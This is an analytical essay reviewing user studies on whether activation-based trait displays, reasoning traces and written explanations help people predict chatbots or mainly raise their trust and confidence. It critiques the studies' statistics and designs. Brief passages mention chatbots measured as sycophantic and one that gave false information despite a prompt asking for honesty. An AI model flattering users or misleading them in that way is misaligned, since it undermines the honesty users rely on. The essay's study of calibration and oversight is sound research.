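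The largest gain was in the predictions people made before chatting. It is also the easiest to explain, because the chart beside the form showed the scores they were trying to match. Anyone who copied the chart exactly would have had no error, but by the same rough estimate, the error fell by only about 0.08. Most participants must therefore have given considerable weight to their own expectations or had trouble turning the chart's wedges into ratings.

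The chart that changed after every message did better than the fixed one on only one measure, how closely people's ratings after the chat matched the average scores (*d* = −0.32, p = .037). The advantage was somewhat clearer once the researchers adjusted for each person's first-session accuracy (p = .018). Karny and colleagues conclude that the changing chart gave people a better overall impression of the conversation. The results for the final scores support this conclusion. If participants had merely copied the last chart they saw, the changing chart should have helped most with those scores, but it had no clear advantage over the fixed one there. To match the average, people had to combine readings from many turns, or at least remember that the last one was not typical.

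The benefits were concentrated in the role-play character, which people had found harder to judge in the first session. A test of whether the display's effect depended on the character gave p = .024 for ratings against average scores. This is encouraging for the view because it suggests that displays help most where people's own judgement is worst. Karny and colleagues argue that companion and role-play services therefore have the most to gain. However, only 40 to 45 people in each group met a given character in the second session, and with only two characters it is hard to say whether the difference came from role-play itself or from something else in that system prompt.

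### What happened to confidence

People without a display rated their ability to predict the chatbot 0.41 points higher on the seven-point scale at the end of the study than at the start (p = .046). Their trust rose by 0.27 points (p = .014). People with a display showed no such rise in either measure.

A rise of 0.41 points is modest, the same as if 41 people in 100 moved up one step and the rest stayed the same. The p-value for predictive ability is only just below .05, the usual threshold for statistical significance. Both p-values are for the change within the group that had no display, so they don't show whether the groups changed by different amounts.

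Still, the accuracy and confidence results together are more informative than the confidence ratings alone. Display users judged the traits more accurately than people without a display and claimed no more ability than at the start, while the other group's confidence rose. If display users had ended up less confident but no more accurate, the chart might simply have discouraged them. The two measures cannot show how overconfident either group was, but a smaller error and a smaller rise in confidence would both bring perceived understanding closer to tested understanding.

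The timing of the surveys leaves open how this happened. Participants rated their confidence before the first session and after the second, but display users saw a chart only in the second. Their confidence may never have changed, or it may have risen during the first session, as it may have for everyone, until the chart brought it back down. If it rose and then fell, the display corrected overconfidence that had already formed. That is a stronger effect than preventing it, and more useful for people who have talked to the same chatbot for months. A third survey between the sessions would have distinguished the two possibilities.

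### How Karny and colleagues interpret the result

Karny and colleagues believe that people who saw a display recognised the limits of their ability to predict the chatbot, while talking without one gave people misleading intuitions. The study's design suggests how this could happen. A participant might read that the chatbot is a bold, independent character, expect it to be blunt, and then see from the chart beside the rating form that it is closer to sycophantic than they thought. During the chat, someone with the changing chart might also see the scores move after an ordinary message and learn that a system prompt does not fully determine how the chatbot will behave. When participants rate how well they can predict the chatbot in the final survey, those who saw a display can draw on these surprises, while the others can judge only from how pleasant or unpleasant the conversation was.

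Confusion about the charts doesn't seem to explain the average participant's caution. On a usability scale from −3 (confusing) to +3 (clear), the fixed chart averaged 1.15 and the changing one 0.60. People also rated the traits more accurately with the charts, so they must have learned something from them. But the usability ratings varied a lot, so confusion may have made some participants less confident while others learned from the display.

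The display may also have changed how people understood the question. Someone who has never thought of a chatbot as having six measurable traits may read "predict its behaviour" as knowing roughly what it will say. After ten minutes with a chart, they may take the same words to mean predicting how sycophantic it will be, which is much harder. They could then give the same rating as at the start even though they understand the chatbot better. Alternatively, they may feel that the chart can predict the chatbot but they cannot. None of these people would be more overconfident, but only some would have discovered a limit to their own understanding, which is what the researchers suppose happened.

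Karny and colleagues draw support from a 2025 study of OnGoal, a chat interface that tracks whether a conversation is meeting the user's goals. People who used an ordinary chat window instead were more likely to assume that the model remembered what they had said earlier. This fits the idea that people trust too much when they cannot see what is going on. However, the same people were less confident when reviewing their goals, which suggests that a lack of visual aids can also make users less sure of themselves.

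### From "reduced" to "temper"

Karny and colleagues first published the paper in May 2026 as *Multi-Turn Neural Transparency*, and wrote in the abstract that transparency "reduced overconfidence". In October, they published a new version with a different title and a more careful abstract, where they wrote that the displays improve people's ratings "while helping temper overconfidence in their predictive abilities".

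The change matters because many readers would take "reduced" to mean that people with a display became less sure of themselves. The surveys show only that they did not become surer. "Temper" is compatible with that result, and "stabilizes", used for the changing display in a heading in the results section, describes it more closely. "Reduced" is defensible if it means less overconfidence than people would otherwise have had, since display users were also more accurate. But a designer who relied on that word might expect a chart to make already overconfident users less confident, which the experiment did not establish.

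In his July interview with MIT, given between the two versions, Pataranutaporn used the phrase "less likely to become overconfident", which describes prevention and fits the data. He also called the field "still a very young research area".

### Support from self-driving cars

No other team appears to have repeated the experiment. MIT Media Lab's *Anthony Baez* page lists it only as a preprint, whereas the 80-person study has appeared in the proceedings of a conference on user interfaces. The closest recent parallel comes from self-driving cars. *System helps humans predict when self-driving cars will make mistakes* (Zewe, 2026) describes CW-Net, a tool that researchers at MIT and the car technology company Motional published in *Nature* in September. It translates the internal processing of the model that plans the car's movements into short phrases such as "approaching stopped vehicle"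 or "close to cyclist".

In tests on a private track, safety drivers who saw these phrases predicted the car's behaviour more accurately. A larger simulator study with non-experts had similar results. The researchers' earlier preprint, *Explainable deep learning improves human mental models of self-driving cars* (2024), argues that the phrases bring the driver's mental model closer to how the system actually makes decisions, so that the driver can allow for its mistakes. The tool, CW-Net, could not detect the concept for bicycles, which suggested to the researchers that the driving model had seen too few cyclists in training.

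CW-Net makes it more plausible that readings from inside a model can improve ordinary people's predictions, which is half of what the first view requires. The other half concerns how sure people are, which the finding does not directly address because it is about how well they predicted the car. Drivers also have an advantage over chatbot users. When the screen shows that the car is approaching a stopped vehicle, the car brakes or fails to brake within seconds, and the driver learns how far to rely on the message. A chatbot user who sees a high sycophancy reading and then gets a compliment has no such feedback and still has to decide whether the compliment was deserved.

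### Limits of the experiment

Karny and colleagues did not preregister the experiment, meaning they did not publicly record their hypotheses and analyses before collecting data, and they say replications should be preregistered. They describe their main comparisons as planned in advance. But the study had several measures of accuracy and three self-ratings, and preregistration would have shown which results they expected and how much weight they meant to give the change in confidence. That would be especially helpful for a result as close to the significance threshold as p = .046.

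The researchers also acknowledge that a ten-minute chat does not represent well the relationships that worry them most. People talk to companion chatbots for days or weeks, over hundreds of messages, and the researchers expect that a changing display might help more, or differently, in those cases. Participants chatted for 20 minutes in total, with a chart for at most ten. That was long enough to show that confidence can rise quickly without a display, but not to show whether display users would stay cautious once the chart became familiar.

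The results come from one small model playing two characters. Karny and colleagues also caution that the AI models they used to rate replies may miss nuances that people would notice, and that the simulated messages may not resemble those real users write to steer a chatbot.

Participants also read a system prompt that someone else had written, but many people write their own for a tutor or companion. People who write their own prompt know what they meant by "be supportive" and may find it harder to believe a chart that contradicts them. They may also start out more confident, which would leave more overconfidence for a display to correct.

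## The view that transparency raises trust and confidence more than understanding

In Karny and colleagues' first experiment, which had 80 participants, people wrote their own prompts. Those who used the display trusted their chatbots more but did not feel better able to predict them. This result is the starting point for the less hopeful view that transparency tools mostly make people feel better about an AI system. Some studies of written explanations and visible reasoning support this view, because they found that confidence or reliance rose while accuracy barely changed.

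### Designing a chatbot with and without a display

The participants, US adults aged 20 to 69, were asked to design a companion chatbot that could offer emotional support in difficult times. Each wrote a system prompt of at least 100 characters, then rated in a survey how well they could predict behaviour they had not intended and how much they trusted the chatbot. They also predicted how strongly it would show eight traits, on scales from 0 to 10 with opposite traits at the two ends.

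Then 42 of them saw the sunburst chart for their prompt, and the other 38 saw a list of the traits with definitions. Everyone had ten minutes to chat and could go back to change the prompt, which cleared the conversation. Afterwards they again rated their trust and their ability to predict the chatbot, and also rated whether they had created the character they wanted.

Participants predicted the traits only before anyone saw a chart, so Karny and colleagues did not test how well people understood the chatbot with the chart displayed. Their experiment can show whether the chart changed people's trust and perceived understanding, but not whether it would have made their predictions more accurate.

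### How people misjudged their own chatbots

The researchers compared predictions with trait scores for 15 of the chart's 16 labels. They left out "toxic" because no chatbot scored as toxic. Predictions correlated with scores for all 15. The correlation for empathy was 0.68, so participants had a fair idea of which prompts would make a chatbot more empathetic.

Participants were much worse at judging how strong a trait would be. Their average prediction was significantly off for 11 of the 15 labels. They expected their chatbots to be more empathetic, encouraging, honest, factual, funny and casual than the scores indicated, and less sycophantic, serious and formal. Karny and colleagues call this an optimism bias. Participants also made two smaller errors in the opposite direction, expecting slightly too little respect and slightly too much antisocial behaviour.

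The figure of 11 counts some mistakes twice. "Honest" and "sycophantic" are two ends of one scale, so a person who expects too much honesty will often expect too little sycophancy. The same goes for "funny" and "serious" and for "casual" and "formal". Even so, participants misjudged at least one end of each of the eight traits.

The rating scale may explain part of this. Its midpoint is 5, which leaves only five steps on each side, and the researchers acknowledge that this could have made predictions look more extreme than people intended. But that effect would exaggerate expectations of both honesty and sycophancy, so it cannot easily explain why people expected too little sycophancy. A misplaced zero point on the sycophancy scale could explain that result.

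### More trust, similar chatbots

After the chat, people with a display rated their trust at 5.60 out of 7 on average, compared with 5.13 for people without one (p = .042, *d* = 0.46). Those with a display rated the chart's helpfulness at 5.98 out of 7 and their desire to see it again at 6.05.

The two groups differed little otherwise. People with the chart wrote an average of 1.64 versions of their prompt, compared with 1.58 for people without it. Both groups' final chatbots had similar trait scores. The groups were about equally confident that they could predict unintended behaviour (p = .525), including harmful behaviour (p = .440), and about equally satisfied with the character they had made.

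Participants had expected too much empathy and honesty, so the chart would typically have shown display users a chatbot that was colder and more sycophantic than they had predicted. Anyone who took that seriously had a reason to trust the chatbot less or to rewrite the prompt. As a group, display users did neither, which is awkward for designers of displays. There were exceptions, including one participant who had asked for truth and honesty, saw on the chart that the chatbot did not prioritise them, and then received false information from it.

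Karny and colleagues interpret the result more favourably. They point out that people who saw the display did not claim to be better at predicting the chatbot, and argue that the chart built trust by making the process visible, not by inflating people's sense of control. The ratings fit this account. But the survey asked about trust in the chatbot, and seeing how a prompt becomes a set of scores gives users little reason to believe that the chatbot won't flatter them.

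### How firm the trust result is

The difference in trust is one of ten comparisons that the researchers made between the groups' survey answers. If a display had no effect on anything and the tests were independent, the chance of at least one p-value below .05 would be

1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.40

This 40% is the chance of at least one false alarm among the ten tests, not the chance that the trust result is false. It also assumes the tests were independent, which they were not. Three compared the groups before anyone saw a chart, four compared them after the chat, and three compared how much their answers had changed. For the four tests after the chat alone, the chance is about 19%. A simple correction divides .05 by the number of tests, which gives a threshold of .005 for ten tests or .0125 for four, and the trust result meets neither.

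A more serious problem is that trust did not rise significantly more in one group than in the other (p = .437). People in the display group already gave somewhat higher trust ratings before they saw the chart. That difference was not significant (p = .193), but it was roughly 0.3 points if ratings were about as spread out before the chat as after it. Most of the final 0.47-point gap may therefore not be due to the display. Karny and colleagues note that trust developed similarly in both groups, yet they write in their abstract that the interface "significantly increased user trust". In the later 246-person experiment, trust rose only among people without a display.

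The results that showed no difference are also weak evidence. With about 40 people in each group, an effect needs a *d* of about 0.63 to have an 80% chance of reaching significance. An effect of 0.36, the size of the displays' effect on rating error in the later experiment, would reach significance only about one time in three. The 80-person experiment makes a large effect on confidence unlikely but does not rule out a modest one in either direction.

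### Why the display may have changed so little

Karny and colleagues suspect the task was too easy. Most sensible prompts produce an acceptable emotional-support chatbot, and its designers may not think much about toxicity or invented facts. They would like to test displays on harder tasks, such as designing a chatbot that must avoid a particular dangerous trait. They also think a single session gave people too little time to learn how prompts and scores relate. Participants in both groups complained that ten minutes was too short.

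The researchers suggest adding a cognitive forcing function, which interrupts quick, automatic thinking. For example, a pop-up could ask users to consider how their prompt has affected the chart.

The data are consistent with these explanations. Participants wrote fewer than two prompts on average and rated their satisfaction at about 6 out of 7 with or without a chart, so they saw little to fix. But many people who make a companion chatbot at home probably also write a prompt, like the result and start talking, without being asked to reconsider. If a display works only when the task is hard or the software requires reflection, a chart on an ordinary companion service may well do no more than reassure people.

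### A display that users could check

Trust can also fall when people see a chatbot's internal workings, as an earlier dashboard shows. In *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024) presented TalkTuner, which displays estimates of the user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status beside the chat. The estimates come from linear probes, simple classifiers trained to read the chatbot's activations. Users can change the estimates and have the chatbot answer again.

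Nineteen people used the chatbot with the dashboard to get advice on an outfit, a trip and an exercise plan. Ten linked their trust to whether the dashboard described them correctly. Trust often dropped when the dashboard exposed stereotypes. One man planning ten days in the Maldives set his socioeconomic status to low, and the chatbot cut the trip to eight days. A woman who got better answers after setting her gender to male said it felt as if there had been "an extra filter" on what she was told.

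These participants knew their own age and gender, so they noticed when the dashboard was wrong, and they could change a reading to see how it affected the answers. People looking at a sycophancy score did not know the true sycophancy of the chatbot they had just designed. These advantages may be why trust matched the evidence more closely with TalkTuner than in the 80-person experiment. The comparison is loose because Chen and colleagues interviewed a small, highly educated group and did not test whether the dashboard helped anyone predict the chatbot's answers.

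### Confidence rising faster than accuracy

Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, measured how accurately people predicted GPT-4's answers and how confident they were in their predictions. The 28 volunteers saw a yes-or-no question with GPT-4's answer, predicted how GPT-4 would answer a related question, and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. They then did the same with GPT-4's explanation of its original answer in view. Hong and Roth asked them to predict the model's answer, not to give their own.

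With the explanations, average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38, while accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4%. Guessing would get 50% right. Each phase had 700 predictions, so the improvement is about 14 more correct predictions, a difference that chance alone could easily produce.

Treating the five-point confidence rating as a percentage gives a sense of scale, although it is not one. If 1 meant 50% confidence, 5 meant 100% and the steps between were even, confidence would have risen from about 78% to 92%, and overconfidence from about 16 to 29 percentage points.

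The benefit depended on the follow-up question. When the question supplied extra facts, accuracy rose from 76% without the explanation to 82% with it. When the question reversed an assumption in the original, accuracy was 36% without the explanation and 40% with it, both worse than guessing. Participants' notes help explain the difference. An explanation was useful when it stated a rule that also covered the new question, but it could mislead when it offered a plausible detail that did not determine the answer. One person read that GPT-4 had compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs, and inferred that it would call police work dangerous.

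Explanations always came second, and no group went through the questions twice without them, which weakens the comparison. Some of the rise in confidence, and some of the small gain in accuracy, may come from seeing the questions again.

Hong and Roth themselves stress that gain, concluding that explanations can help people understand a model even if the explanations do not faithfully describe how it reached its answer. Their tests with AI models as judges give this some support. Explanations improved a weaker judge's accuracy by about 30 percentage points and a stronger one's by about 15. The judges could decline to guess, so part of the improvement may come from answering more often. Still, the results suggest that the explanations contained useful information that most people missed, even though reading them made people feel more certain.

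### Reliance rising faster than accuracy

Overconfidence matters most when people act on it. In *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?*, He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju (2025) of Delft University of Technology tested how explanations affect decisions about loans. (XAI stands for explainable AI.) Each of the 306 participants judged ten applications, first alone, then with the chance to change their decision after seeing advice from an AI system that was right 70% of the time.

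One group saw only the advice. A second had a dashboard with five kinds of explanation, such as which facts about the applicant mattered most, or the smallest change that would have reversed the advice. Three more groups got these explanations through a chat. The first chat followed a script, the second also steered people towards the facts they had based their own decision on, and the third ran on GPT-4 and accepted any question.

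| | Final decisions that agreed with the AI | Correct first decisions kept when the AI was wrong | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice only | 74% | 57% | 62% |
| Dashboard | 86% | 29% | 65% |
| Scripted chat | 89% | 23% | 67% |
| Scripted chat with steering | 85% | 26% | 64% |
| GPT-4 chat | 89% | 11% | 63% |

Every kind of explanation made people agree with the AI more often, including when their first answer was right and the AI's was wrong. Explanations also led some people to accept good advice. In the scripted chat, people who started with a wrong answer switched to the AI's correct one 60% of the time, compared with 35% for those given only advice. The two effects largely cancelled out, and final accuracy did not differ significantly (p = .059).

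He and colleagues measured trust with a questionnaire in three parts. People with the dashboard or a scripted chat found the AI more understandable and predictable than people with advice only did, and they relied on it much more. But the groups did not differ significantly on trust in the narrow sense, measured by ratings of the AI's reliability and of general trust.

To test actual understanding, the researchers asked participants which three facts had mattered most to their decisions and compared the answers with the AI's ranking. The GPT-4 group did significantly worse than the other groups that received explanations, although it spent the most time on the study, averaging 62 minutes compared with 22 for people who received only advice. According to the abstract, chat improved understanding compared with the dashboard, but the tests showed no significant improvement.

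He and colleagues attribute the excessive reliance to the illusion of explanatory depth. This is plausible, but they did not test for the illusion by asking people to explain how the AI decides.

### Watching a model reason

Many current models work through a problem in writing before answering it, and companies often show users this reasoning trace or a summary of it. The trace looks like a record of how the model reached its answer, but researchers have found that it can differ from the computation that produced the answer.

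Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, tested whether such texts help people spot wrong answers. They showed five groups of 25 high-school graduates a model's answers to problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam. The answers were too hard for most participants to check. Each person judged eight answers, half of them wrong, and earned 25 cents for every correct judgement. Because of this even split, the share of wrong answers that people rejected can be calculated from the published figures.

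| | Correct answers accepted | Wrong answers rejected | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 61% | 47% | 54% |
| Reasoning trace | 76% | 45% | 60% |
| Summary of the trace | 65% | 48% | 56% |
| Explanation supporting the answer | 75% | 42% | 58% |
| Arguments for and against | 68% | 53% | 60% |

Palod and colleagues call reasoning traces "persuasive but not informative", but the figures support only part of that. Traces raised acceptance of right answers by 15 percentage points and of wrong answers by about 2. If they had merely made people more inclined to agree, acceptance of wrong answers would have risen more. The traces seem to have helped people somewhat to recognise when the model was right, but not to catch its mistakes. Showing arguments for and against an answer raised acceptance of right answers by about 7 points and lowered acceptance of wrong ones by about 6. For the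 summary of the trace, the changes were only about 4 points and 1 point. With about 200 judgements per group, a difference of six or seven points in accuracy could be due to chance.

Readers spot some flaws in an AI model's reasoning more often than others. Park, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Critical or Compliant?*, gave 800 people one moral scenario each, with an image, a short text, and an AI model's verdict and reasoning. In some versions the researchers had removed a step, inserted a contradiction or invented a detail. Participants noticed 69% of the contradictions and 66% of the invented details, but only 39% of the missing steps. About 16% reported an error in reasoning that had none.

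Trust fell when the reasoning had obvious flaws. It averaged 3.23 out of 7 for sound reasoning, 2.86 with a missing step, 2.33 with a contradiction and 2.22 with an invented detail. But confident wording, such as "without doubt", reduced by about 40% the odds that participants would report an error, and left their trust unchanged. Park and colleagues showed everyone some reasoning, so their experiment cannot show whether displaying it raises trust.

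*Watching AI Think* reports a 2026 experiment on chatbots that people turn to with personal problems. Before replying, the chatbot showed no thinking, thinking that expressed emotional support, or thinking that emphasised expertise. Participants' trust and their impressions of the chatbot's empathy differed between the versions. The researchers describe visible thinking as a form of self-presentation. Designers can choose its tone and so change users' impressions of the chatbot.

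The clearest counterexample is ReTrace, a tool that turns a long reasoning trace into an interactive chart of its phases, such as defining the problem, trying a solution and checking it. *ReTrace* (Felder, Miller and colleagues, 2025) had 18 people study traces as plain text and in two kinds of chart. People summarised the model's strategy better with the charts. Their estimates of how much of the trace was spent on checking were typically off by 0.3 percentage points, compared with 14.6 for plain text, but the charts displayed that share directly. Confidence was about the same with every version, and 16 or 17 of the 18 people correctly judged whether the final answer was right.

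ReTrace thus improved understanding without making people more confident. However, the improvement was in understanding a text in front of them, and Felder and colleagues did not ask them to predict what the model would do next. The problems were also easy, so accuracy and confidence had little room to rise.

### Transparency does not always raise confidence

Studies differ on whether transparency makes people feel more knowledgeable. *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026) reports that people felt they understood visualisations of an AI system's decisions better when a language model had added a written explanation. They also trusted the system more, and the statistical analysis linked the extra trust to the extra feeling of understanding. In the 80-person experiment, by contrast, trust was higher but perceived understanding was not.

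Other studies found no such increase in trust or confidence. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), about 200 people made decisions with AI advice, accompanied by one of two kinds of explanation or none. Average confidence was between 5.70 and 5.78 out of 7 in all three groups, and the groups reported relying on the AI to a similar degree. *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (2026) tested warnings about using chatbots for health information. Adding an explanation of how the mistakes arise had no significant effect on trust (p = .071) or on people's confidence in their decisions (p = .773).

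A rise in confidence can also be justified. In a small study reported in *LLM4Trust* (2026), 20 volunteers answered 12 questions about whether to trust someone or something, with and without a language model's explanations. The explanations raised their accuracy by 29% and their confidence by 25%.

The effect of transparency seems to depend heavily on the task. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) describes experiments with visual puzzles and with logic questions from a law-school admission test. On the visual puzzles, people were no more accurate with explanations than with the AI's answer alone. The researchers conclude that designers should match the form of help to the task. These mixed results count against a general rule that transparency inflates confidence, but a particular explanation could still do so.

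### Whether activation displays are different

Most of this evidence concerns explanations in words, and defenders of activation displays can object that readings of a model's activations are different. Chen and colleagues built TalkTuner on activations because language models often give convincing but false accounts of how they arrived at an answer. Karny and colleagues likewise contrast their approach with after-the-fact rationalisations.

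The objection has some force. A model that has made a mistake can write a fluent, plausible argument for it, leaving the reader to find the flaw. A trait score comes from a fixed calculation and contains no argument, and it can be unflattering even when the reply is charming. It also describes a tendency, which is closer to what a user needs to predict a chatbot's behavior than the reasons behind one answer are.

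The Delft study supports this in part. The dashboard and the GPT-4 chat drew on the same explanation methods, but people kept only 11% of their correct decisions against wrong advice with the chat, compared with 29% with the dashboard. Fluent conversation apparently made matters worse. But people given no explanation kept 57%, so the dashboard also increased misplaced reliance. Its explanations were calculated by software from the loan system's inputs and outputs, though not its activations, and no language model wrote them. An explanation can therefore increase misplaced reliance without being made up.

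A faithful reading also helps only if people can use it to make better predictions, and they can easily misread a correct figure such as "80% empathetic". Hong and Roth's explanations may have improved predictions slightly without being faithful.

The best available test of activation displays is the 246-person experiment, in which people with a chart judged the traits more accurately and did not become more confident. This view predicts the opposite. The case against activation displays therefore depends mainly on the trust ratings of 80 people, which may have differed before anyone saw a chart. The case against written explanations is stronger, because Hong and Roth found a large rise in confidence with little gain in accuracy, and He and colleagues found that people gave up correct decisions.

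## The view that people see the limits of their understanding only when tested

According to the third view, transparency tools often leave overconfidence in place because people can look at a chart or read an explanation without testing their understanding. Someone can see a long "empathetic" wedge and feel that they know the chatbot without ever having to say what it will do next. People discover the gaps in their understanding by predicting or explaining something and then seeing where they went wrong, as Rozenblit and Keil's participants did with zippers.

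### The loan experiment

The main evidence predates today's chatbots and concerns a model that predicts loan defaults. In *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!*, Chromik, Eiband and colleagues (2021) had people play private lenders on a fictional website. Participants saw a table of 16 loan requests, each with the model's estimate of the risk that the borrower would miss a payment. The model combined 100 decision trees, so it was far smaller than a language model but still too complicated to follow by hand.

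Its explanations were coloured cells in the table. A fact about the applicant appeared in red if it raised the estimate and in blue if it lowered it, with stronger colours for bigger effects. For one applicant, having three or more dependents lowered the starting estimate of 32% by 7 percentage points.

The experiment had five stages. Participants first spent about five minutes with only the model's estimates, trying to work out how it arrived at them. They then explored the coloured table for up to ten minutes, and could call up new requests or invent an applicant to see what the model would predict. Next they wrote 50 to 100 words on how the model behaved. They then took an eight-question test. In six questions, they chose which of five ranges the model's estimate for an applicant would fall into, and in the other two they picked which of three applicants had the highest or lowest risk.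 Finally, they saw their answers beside the model's, the number that matched, and an explanation of each estimate.

After each stage, participants rated their understanding from 1 to 7. A 4 meant they thought they knew which facts mattered more than others, and a 7 meant they thought they also knew how much each fact counted and how the facts interacted.

Chromik and colleagues studied two samples. Forty people from a university mailing list skipped the first stage and took part while a researcher supervised by video call. Another 107 people, recruited online, worked alone.

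| Average self-rating after | Supervised (40) | Online (107) |
|---|---|---|
| Seeing the estimates alone | – | 4.33 |
| Exploring the explanations | 4.60 | 4.75 |
| Writing an explanation | 3.95 | 4.61 |
| Taking the test | 4.10 | 4.63 |
| Seeing the results | 3.73 | 3.64 |

In the online group, the explanations significantly raised people's ratings of their own understanding. Writing an explanation and taking the test then made almost no difference, and only seeing their test results lowered the ratings significantly. About two-thirds of participants lowered their rating at that point, and the average fell by a full point, to below where it had been before they saw any explanations. They had matched the model on 2.66 of the 8 questions, compared with 1.86 expected from guessing. So they had learned something about the model but, judging by their revised ratings, less than they had thought.

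People did badly on the test, but their confidence did not change. A wrong prediction feels much like a right one until someone marks it. A person explaining how a zipper works can notice that they have run out of things to say, but someone who ticks "41–60%" for an applicant's risk has answered the question and has no reason to doubt the answer.

In the supervised group, writing an explanation did lower the ratings significantly, and nearly half of the participants lowered their own. This group spent an average of 10.9 minutes writing, compared with 6.7 online. Chromik and colleagues conclude that explaining something to yourself exposes gaps only if you are willing to make the effort. This is plausible, but they did not randomly assign people to the two groups. The supervised participants were mostly young people recruited through a university, and some may have rated themselves more modestly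 because a researcher was watching.

### What this implies for a display without a test

A user who looks at an activation display and then starts chatting is like a participant at the second stage of the loan experiment, when people rated their understanding highest. Chatting won't necessarily lower that rating, because a chatbot's replies aren't marked as expected or unexpected. In the 246-person experiment by Karny and colleagues, confidence rose among people without a display. They were in the same position as Chromik's participants after the test but before the results.

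A designer who accepted this view would have users make a prediction before the display showed them any information. For example, users might rate how sycophantic they expect the chatbot to be, then see its score beside their own rating, with the difference shown.

Testing users' understanding is harder for a chatbot than for a loan model. The right answer in the loan test was whatever the model predicted, so nobody could dispute it. A trait score is an estimate, and if its zero point is in the wrong place, the display would mark good predictions as mistakes. Users would then learn to predict the display instead of the chatbot. They could instead predict whether the chatbot will object to a reckless plan, then send it the plan and read the reply. This test needs no activations, though a single reply may not be typical.

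### Making people stop and think

Some designers have tried interrupting people instead of marking their answers. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) showed 199 people photos of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a lower-carbohydrate one that tasted similar. A simulated AI system suggested replacements and explained how much each would cut the carbohydrates and how similar its flavour was to the original. The system identified the right ingredient to remove 75% of the time.

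In two versions, the suggestion and explanation appeared immediately. Three others added an obstacle, called a cognitive forcing function. People had to make their own choice first, wait 30 seconds for the suggestion, or click a button to see it.

When the system picked the wrong ingredient, people followed it 64% of the time if the advice appeared at once and 48% of the time if there was an obstacle. They found the right ingredient 8% of the time with immediate advice and 27% of the time with an obstacle. People with no AI advice found it 49% of the time, so the obstacles undid less than half of the harm. Accuracy across all the questions, including those where the AI was right, was practically the same with and without obstacles, so people who stopped to think probably rejected some good advice as well.

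Buçinca and colleagues also found that people coped best with wrong advice in the versions they liked and trusted least. The obstacles mainly helped people who enjoy demanding mental work, raising their share of fully correct answers to the misleading questions from 2% to 11%. Among the others, the share rose from 3% to 6%, which could be chance. The experiment shows that obstacles can make people less likely to follow a system's advice, but it doesn't establish whether they make people less overconfident, because it measured what people chose and not how well they thought they understood the system.

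A question can also interrupt a reader. In *Don't Just Tell Me, Ask Me*, Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2023) had 204 people judge whether socially divisive statements were logically sound. People who got the AI system's information as a question were better at spotting flawed statements than people who got an explanation or no help. The explanations came from a system that was always correct, so anyone who simply believed them would have done well. A chatbot's display might similarly put the question "Would it tell you if your plan were bad?" beside the sycophancy score.

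Microsoft's *AI-framed questioning*, a page of design guidance, recommends such questions. It also warns that measures meant to reduce overreliance on AI can backfire, and advises designers to test them with their own users.

Neither experiment shows that any benefit lasted after the prompts were removed. *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (2024) is more encouraging. The study's explanations contrasted the AI's reasoning with the answer a person would probably give, so readers who had made the usual mistake could see it. These explanations improved people's skill at the task more than ordinary ones did, without making decisions less accurate. But chatbot users lack skill at predicting the AI, which is different from skill at a task.

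### Showing people what an explanation leaves out

Even people who read an explanation carefully can draw conclusions it doesn't support. Xuan, Small and colleagues (2024), in *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword*, gave 200 people explanations of simple models and asked them to judge some statements that followed from the explanation and others about things it did not cover. The explanations that people understood best were also the ones they most often read too much into. People who wrongly thought an explanation settled a question were more confident than those who saw that it did not.

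Explanations can hide basic faults. *The Illusion of Competence* (Sieker, Junker and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment in which 160 people rated AI systems that answer questions about pictures. Participants saw the pictures in colour. For half of the pictures, the researchers secretly gave the systems a black-and-white copy, choosing cases where this led to a wrong answer. One system given a grey picture of a summer scene answered that it was autumn "because the trees are green and the grass is dry", although it could not have seen any green. Explanations generally made people rate the systems as more competent, whether or not the systems had received colour, although the researchers had expected such remarks to reveal the fault.

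One remedy is to pair explanations so that each corrects the likely misreading of the other. Xuan, Sokol and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging Complementary AI Explanations to Mitigate Misunderstanding in XAI*, give the example of a model that predicts heart attacks. A chart shows that cholesterol contributes most to a patient's risk, so the patient concludes that lowering cholesterol is enough. A second explanation lists the smallest set of changes that would alter the prediction, which turns out to be lower blood pressure combined with more exercise. On its own, that list could mislead the patient into thinking cholesterol unimportant. They describe what explanation Y adds to explanation X as

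new information = H(Y) − I(X;Y)

where H(Y) is how much understandable information Y contains and I(X;Y) is how much of it X already provides. The overlap should be small, so that the second explanation is worth reading, but not zero, or people will be unable to connect the two. The formula is a guide for designers more than something they can calculate exactly, since H depends on rough measures such as the number of facts shown. The 2025 paper did not test the idea on users.

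In a follow-up study, *Explanation Navigator*, Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi (2026) first interviewed nine people about a model that scored requests for a higher credit limit. Participants rarely noticed when an explanation did not contain what they wanted to know. Instead, they made up a rule for reading the answer off the chart, such as assuming that the steepest curve marked the most important fact. Seeing all the explanations together on a dashboard did not reliably correct these misreadings. Some participants ignored whatever contradicted their reading, and others took a chance agreement between two charts as proof that they had been right.

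The researchers then built a chatbot that answers questions about an explanation. If the explanation doesn't contain the answer, the chatbot says so, gives the reason, and shows another explanation that does. They tested it with 316 people and two kinds of chart. One showed how much each fact contributed to an applicant's score, and the other showed how the score would change if one fact changed. Participants practised on two applicants and then answered questions about two new ones without the chatbot. "Cannot tell from this explanation" was always an option, and it was the right answer to six of the ten questions.

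| Share of unanswerable questions recognised | Contribution chart | Change chart |
|---|---|---|
| Explanation only | 28.7% | 16.4% |
| Chatbot states the limits | 49.7% | 34.3% |
| Chatbot states the limits and offers another explanation | 65.7% | 60.6% |

With the full chatbot, people's accuracy also rose on the questions that could be answered from the charts, by about 13 percentage points for both charts. If the chatbot had only got them used to hearing "cannot tell", they would have overused that option and done worse on these questions. They had become better at distinguishing the questions that could be answered from those that couldn't, which is a gain in understanding as well as caution. Xuan and colleagues did not measure confidence, so the gain in caution is inferred from people's answers.

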